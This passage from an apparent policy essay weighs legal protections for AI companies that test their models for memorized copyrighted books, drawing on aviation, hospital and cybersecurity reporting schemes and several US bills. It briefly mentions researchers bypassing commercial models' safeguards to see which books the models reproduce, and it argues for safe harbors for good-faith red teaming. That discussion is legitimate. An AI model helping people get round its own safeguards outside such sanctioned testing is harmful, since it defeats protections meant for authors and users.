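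| Use restriction | Lets the claim go ahead, but bars certain evidence from proving certain points | Companies that investigate themselves | Plaintiffs who need that evidence |
| Confidential reporting | Lets a regulator or neutral body learn of a problem without naming who reported it | People who report, and others in the industry who learn from them | Anyone who wants to know which company had the problem |
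| Protection for outside researchers | Stops a company from suing or banning people who test its product in good faith | Researchers, and plaintiffs who can cite their results | Companies, which lose some control over what comes out |

Confidentiality alone gives a company little protection in court. Even if a regulator promises never to publish a report, a judge can order the company to hand over its own copy unless a statute forbids it.

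### Pilots, airlines and crash investigators

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly made the same mistake, but United had warned only its own pilots. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the crash investigation revealed how little information the industry shared and led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA says NASA removes identifying details from the reports and publishes its findings. NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences, which makes it easier to trust.

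The FAA promises not to use a report "(or information derived therefrom)" in any enforcement action, except in cases of accidents or crimes, according to the rule quoted in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED*. The FAA can still find that a pilot it catches by other means broke the rules, but he can avoid a fine or suspension. To qualify, according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, he must have broken the rules inadvertently and reported it within 10 days, and the FAA must not have found him in violation in the previous five years. The promise does not bind private plaintiffs, and anyone can still use radar tracks, recordings and witnesses.

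NASA has received more than 1.5 million reports since April 1976, which the flight-training site Boldmethod calls a huge success. The number shows that people will report their own mistakes under these terms, although AOPA notes that pilots often file to protect themselves by qualifying for the waiver. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports.

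An AI company is more like an airline than a pilot, and the FAA has a separate programme for airlines. Participating airlines collect flight-recorder data, look for trends and let the agency inspect the results (FAA, 2022). The agency agrees not to use the data in enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, an airline's plan must include procedures for correcting the problems it finds.

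Private plaintiffs can sometimes still get airlines' safety reports. After a Comair flight crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal judge refused to recognise a privilege for reports that employees had filed under a similar voluntary programme. A Florida judge had recognised a limited privilege in 1997, after a crash in Colombia.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. By statute, no part of a Board report on an accident may be admitted as evidence or used in a suit for damages over anything the report mentions. The Board interprets this restriction to cover its own findings, including the probable cause, but not its investigators' factual reports. A widow suing an airline can therefore use the measurements from the wreckage, but she has to hire an expert to explain them.

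Manufacturers and airlines help the Board with its investigations, and they might be more guarded if its conclusions decided who paid damages. That reasoning is plausible but hard to test, because Congress has kept a rule like this in place since the 1930s and there is no comparable period without one.

### Hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 goes further than the NTSB rule. If a hospital prepares an analysis of a medical error for a federally listed patient safety organisation and reports it there, the analysis is privileged, so plaintiffs can't obtain it in discovery or use it in court. There are narrow exceptions, such as for evidence of a crime.

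The Act doesn't protect the patient's medical record, billing records or anything else that exists separately from the reporting system. A hospital can't make a chart secret by attaching it to a report. Litigation over this boundary has still gone on for years, much of it about documents that state law requires. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that the Act did not shield reports of harmful incidents that state law required hospitals to keep.

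In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80 percent said its feedback had helped prevent later harm, but this is the hospitals' own opinion, and the study had no comparison group. Harm remains common. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates and colleagues, 2023) reports at least one adverse event in nearly a quarter of a sample of 2018 admissions to Massachusetts hospitals. There might have been more harm without the Act, but no study has established that.

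### Cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers companies that share technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious address, and ways to defend against it. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the act limits their liability for sharing, exempts what they share from public-records requests and preserves any legal privilege. A legal update on Mondaq also lists protection from antitrust claims and limits on how regulators may use the information. Customers who lose their data in the attack can still sue the company over its poor security and demand its logs.

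The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. It had lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and briefly in early 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). Banks and utilities want it extended through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, Roll Call reports in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

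Legal protection has not guaranteed sharing. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that participation in the government's automated exchange had fallen to its lowest level since 2017, although the protections had not changed. Companies also need to get something useful in return. An AI company deciding whether to report that its model had memorized a book would have similar doubts about what it would gain, and it would be wary of a protection that might expire before anyone sued.

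### The privilege that courts won't create

Companies have asked judges to protect their internal reviews even without a statute. The idea of a privilege for self-critical analysis comes from a 1970 case in which a federal court in Washington shielded a hospital's staff reviews of patient care. The court reasoned that doctors would not criticize each other honestly if their words could be used in a malpractice suit.

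Most federal courts have since rejected the privilege or confined it narrowly. In 1990 the Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a similar one for universities' confidential tenure reviews. Two years later the Ninth Circuit held that the privilege, even if it existed, would not cover a shipping company's routine safety reviews. The court thought companies would keep looking for hazards anyway to avoid being sued.

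That reasoning applies better to ships than to language models. If a shipping company doesn't inspect its decks, passengers will soon be injured, but if an AI company doesn't measure memorization, neither it nor the novelists may ever learn which novels its model can reproduce. Still, the courts have good reason to be reluctant, because a privilege created by judges wouldn't require companies to report, meet a deadline or fix anything, whereas a legislature can attach those conditions.

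### From immunity to evidence in California

California's SB 813 became law without the immunity it originally proposed. The March 2025 version would have let a defendant defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private organisation designated by the Attorney General had certified the AI model or application. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates the problem using the example of a company that notices serious safety faults in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee also warned that companies using a certified product would have a reason "not to examine the potential dangers", since ignorance would protect them from a charge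 of intent. Certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, though plaintiffs could rebut it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a later version dropped the presumption too. The governor signed the final text on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to set criteria for expert AI auditors by the start of 2028, but does not require any company to hire one.

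GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the law, under which an audit's use of a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" when someone sues over harm from an AI system. This is close to what California's consumer lawyers wanted in 2025, when they argued that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with good standards. The law gives companies no protection for what an auditor finds, so a company that commissions an audit gains an argument to use in court but may also create evidence against itself.

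### Illinois and Congress

As introduced, Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would offer much broader protection. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, or conduct by a model acting largely on its own that would be a crime if a person did it.

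The conditions for immunity are weak. The protocol has to give only "high-level" summaries of most subjects, and the developer can redact "proprietary information" as well as trade secrets. The developer must follow its protocol before releasing the model, but the bill doesn't require it to keep following the protocol afterwards to stay protected. If tests after release revealed a danger, a developer that did nothing could keep its immunity unless a court found its inaction reckless.

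OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the exchange of weak requirements for near-total protection "pretty indefensible". His argument is stronger, because the bill would remove liability for the largest disasters, where a company's own losses are least likely to match the harm. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and it appears to have stalled there. The bill wouldn't have helped AI companies in the disputes over books, because a state can't excuse infringement of federal copyright.

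The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would instead require large developers to hire licensed auditors twice a year and give them unredacted records. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a federal centre would review the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General for enforcement. The committee mentions no limit on using the results in court. The closest federal counterpart to the Illinois bill is Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, which has not become law. It would protect developers from some suits over errors in AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published specified information about their models.

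### Protecting outside researchers

Independent researchers face a different risk, which is that a company may close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use. Those terms often forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, as Ahmed and colleagues had to do with two commercial models to see which books the models would reproduce.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to make two promises to researchers who test models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing problems. The first, a legal promise, is not to sue them. The second, a technical promise, is not to suspend their accounts for the testing, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualifies. Without the second promise, a company could still end a study by suspending the researchers' accounts.

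The follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), borrows from software security. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of reports and protect the people who send them, and a centre that passes each report to every developer the flaw may affect. The centre would be especially useful for reports of memorization, since several companies may have trained on the same pirated collection.

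Both papers mainly propose voluntary action by companies, and Congress has not enacted the proposals. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused a related request to exempt AI safety researchers from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks. It found that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' terms, not from the ban.

Of the four designs, protecting outside researchers disadvantages an author least. She loses no evidence, and she may gain some because her expert can rely on what the researchers find. The companies' best objection is that people could claim to be researchers while extracting books or weapons instructions for their own use. Rules on disclosure and on handling the extracted text would address much of this risk. But outsiders can't test a model before its release or search its training data, so protecting them doesn't replace testing by the company.

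### A thousand books

Suppose a lab has bought 1,000 novels, trained a model on them and plans to train its next model on the same text. It measures how much of each novel the first model can reproduce, finds that the model can recite more than half the text of 40 novels, and reports the results to a neutral body. Suppose also that Congress has passed a use restriction that bars anyone from using the report to prove that the lab infringed copyright wilfully. The novelists' lawyers can still obtain the report and use it to prove anything else. They can also inspect the weights and training data and question the engineers.

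At about $120 a book, the cost of Ahmed and colleagues' Claude run on *Harry Potter*, testing 1,000 books would come to $120,000, and a lab with access to its own weights would probably pay less. The legal risk is much larger. Assume a 40 percent chance that the lab loses on fair use, that the report makes a finding of wilfulness 20 percentage points more likely, and that such a finding adds $50,000 to the award for each book. Without the restriction, the report's expected cost is:

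0.40 × 0.20 × 1,000 × $50,000 = $4 million

The restriction is meant to remove that risk, but as written it might not. A lawyer could ask an engineer under oath whether she knew in March that the model could recite a certain novel. If she had learned this from the test, she would have to say yes, and the jury would learn what the lab knew without seeing the report. The restriction therefore has to cover testimony about what the lab learned from the test, but only on the question of wilfulness. If the lab also knew from a customer's complaint, the jury could still hear about the complaint.

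One of the 40 novelists has a valid claim. She can still recover her losses, the lab's profits from the infringement or ordinary statutory damages. What she gives up is some of her chance at a larger award: 20 percentage points of $50,000, or $10,000 on average. In return she may get a report that would not otherwise exist. Suppose it saves her $15,000 in expert fees. Whether she comes out ahead depends on whether the lab would have run the test anyway:

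| | Lab seldom tests without protection | Lab would test anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a test without the restriction | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of a test with it | 90% | 90% |
| Report's value to her without the restriction | 0.30 × $25,000 = $7,500 | 0.90 × $25,000 = $22,500 |
| Report's value to her with it | 0.90 × $15,000 = $13,500 | 0.90 × $15,000 = $13,500 |
| Her gain or loss | +$6,000 | −$9,000 |

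The figures are invented, but the comparison matters for any real proposal. Google already publishes average memorization rates, so protecting those tests would harm authors without giving them anything in return. Protection makes more sense for results that companies don't seem to publish, such as those for named books. The case for protection would also be weaker if Congress made the test compulsory, because a lab could no longer avoid the risk by not testing. Protection might still encourage labs to report thoroughly and frankly instead of doing the minimum.

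The public gains if the neutral body publishes results that people can compare. If it kept everything secret, the public would benefit only from whatever repairs the lab chose to make. The body should choose the books, since a lab could pick obscure ones, and use the same prompts, thresholds and controls for every lab. It should also publish how many books each model can largely recite, because an average would hide them. Other developers could then see whose methods work.

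### Objections and conditions

A lab might try to keep embarrassing emails out of court by sending them to the body with its report. The hospital law addresses this by protecting only what someone creates for the report, not existing records. Congress should also avoid the aviation rule's words "or information derived therefrom". If those words applied to all uses of the report, the lab could argue that an author's own extraction test was tainted because her expert had read the report first. The author would then have to prove where each of her ideas came from.

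The most serious objection is that a lab could learn about the 40 novels, do nothing and stay protected. A duty to fix the problem by a deadline would prevent that. The lab might have 90 days to stop its product from reciting the books and would have to retest the next model before releasing it. If it missed the deadline or the next model failed, the report could then be used to prove wilfulness in anything the lab did after receiving the results. The rule should also define "fix", because a filter alone leaves the text in the weights. The next model should therefore be tested with any filter bypassed.

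Deterrence would weaken, but less than under immunity. The 1,000 books would still expose the lab to as much as $30 million in ordinary statutory damages, and emails showing that it knew it was breaking the law would still count towards a wilfulness finding. The lab also shouldn't be able to use the report selectively, so if it cited its careful testing to the jury as evidence of good faith, the novelists should be able to cite the results. A lab that a court had recently found to be a wilful infringer could lose access to the scheme, much as a pilot with a recent violation can't get the FAA's waiver.

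Some compensation would be lost under any conditions, but two would reduce the loss. First, after the 90 days, the body should tell the 40 novelists what the lab had found, since many would otherwise never know they had a claim. Second, the three-year limit on copyright claims should be paused while the report is confidential.

The lab might also lie, for example by reporting 4 books instead of 40. A materially false or incomplete report should lose all protection from the start, and the penalty should exceed what the lab hoped to save. The body would need the right to rerun a sample of the tests, because otherwise the lie would go undetected until an author's expert found it.

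With these conditions, the design is worth trying for copyright, because authors can prove infringement without showing what the lab knew, and their experts can repeat the test on the same weights. A pilot scheme with an end date would show whether labs that had not been testing began to do so. Congress would have to enact it, and it wouldn't bind foreign courts, so a lab might still worry that its report would reach a judge in Munich.

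The same restriction would be much harder to justify in a case like *Raine*. The family's negligence claim and any punitive damages depend heavily on what OpenAI knew and when. Their experts can't easily recreate tests of how ChatGPT behaved with distressed users before Adam died, so barring the company's findings could take away most of the case as well as the chance of a larger award.
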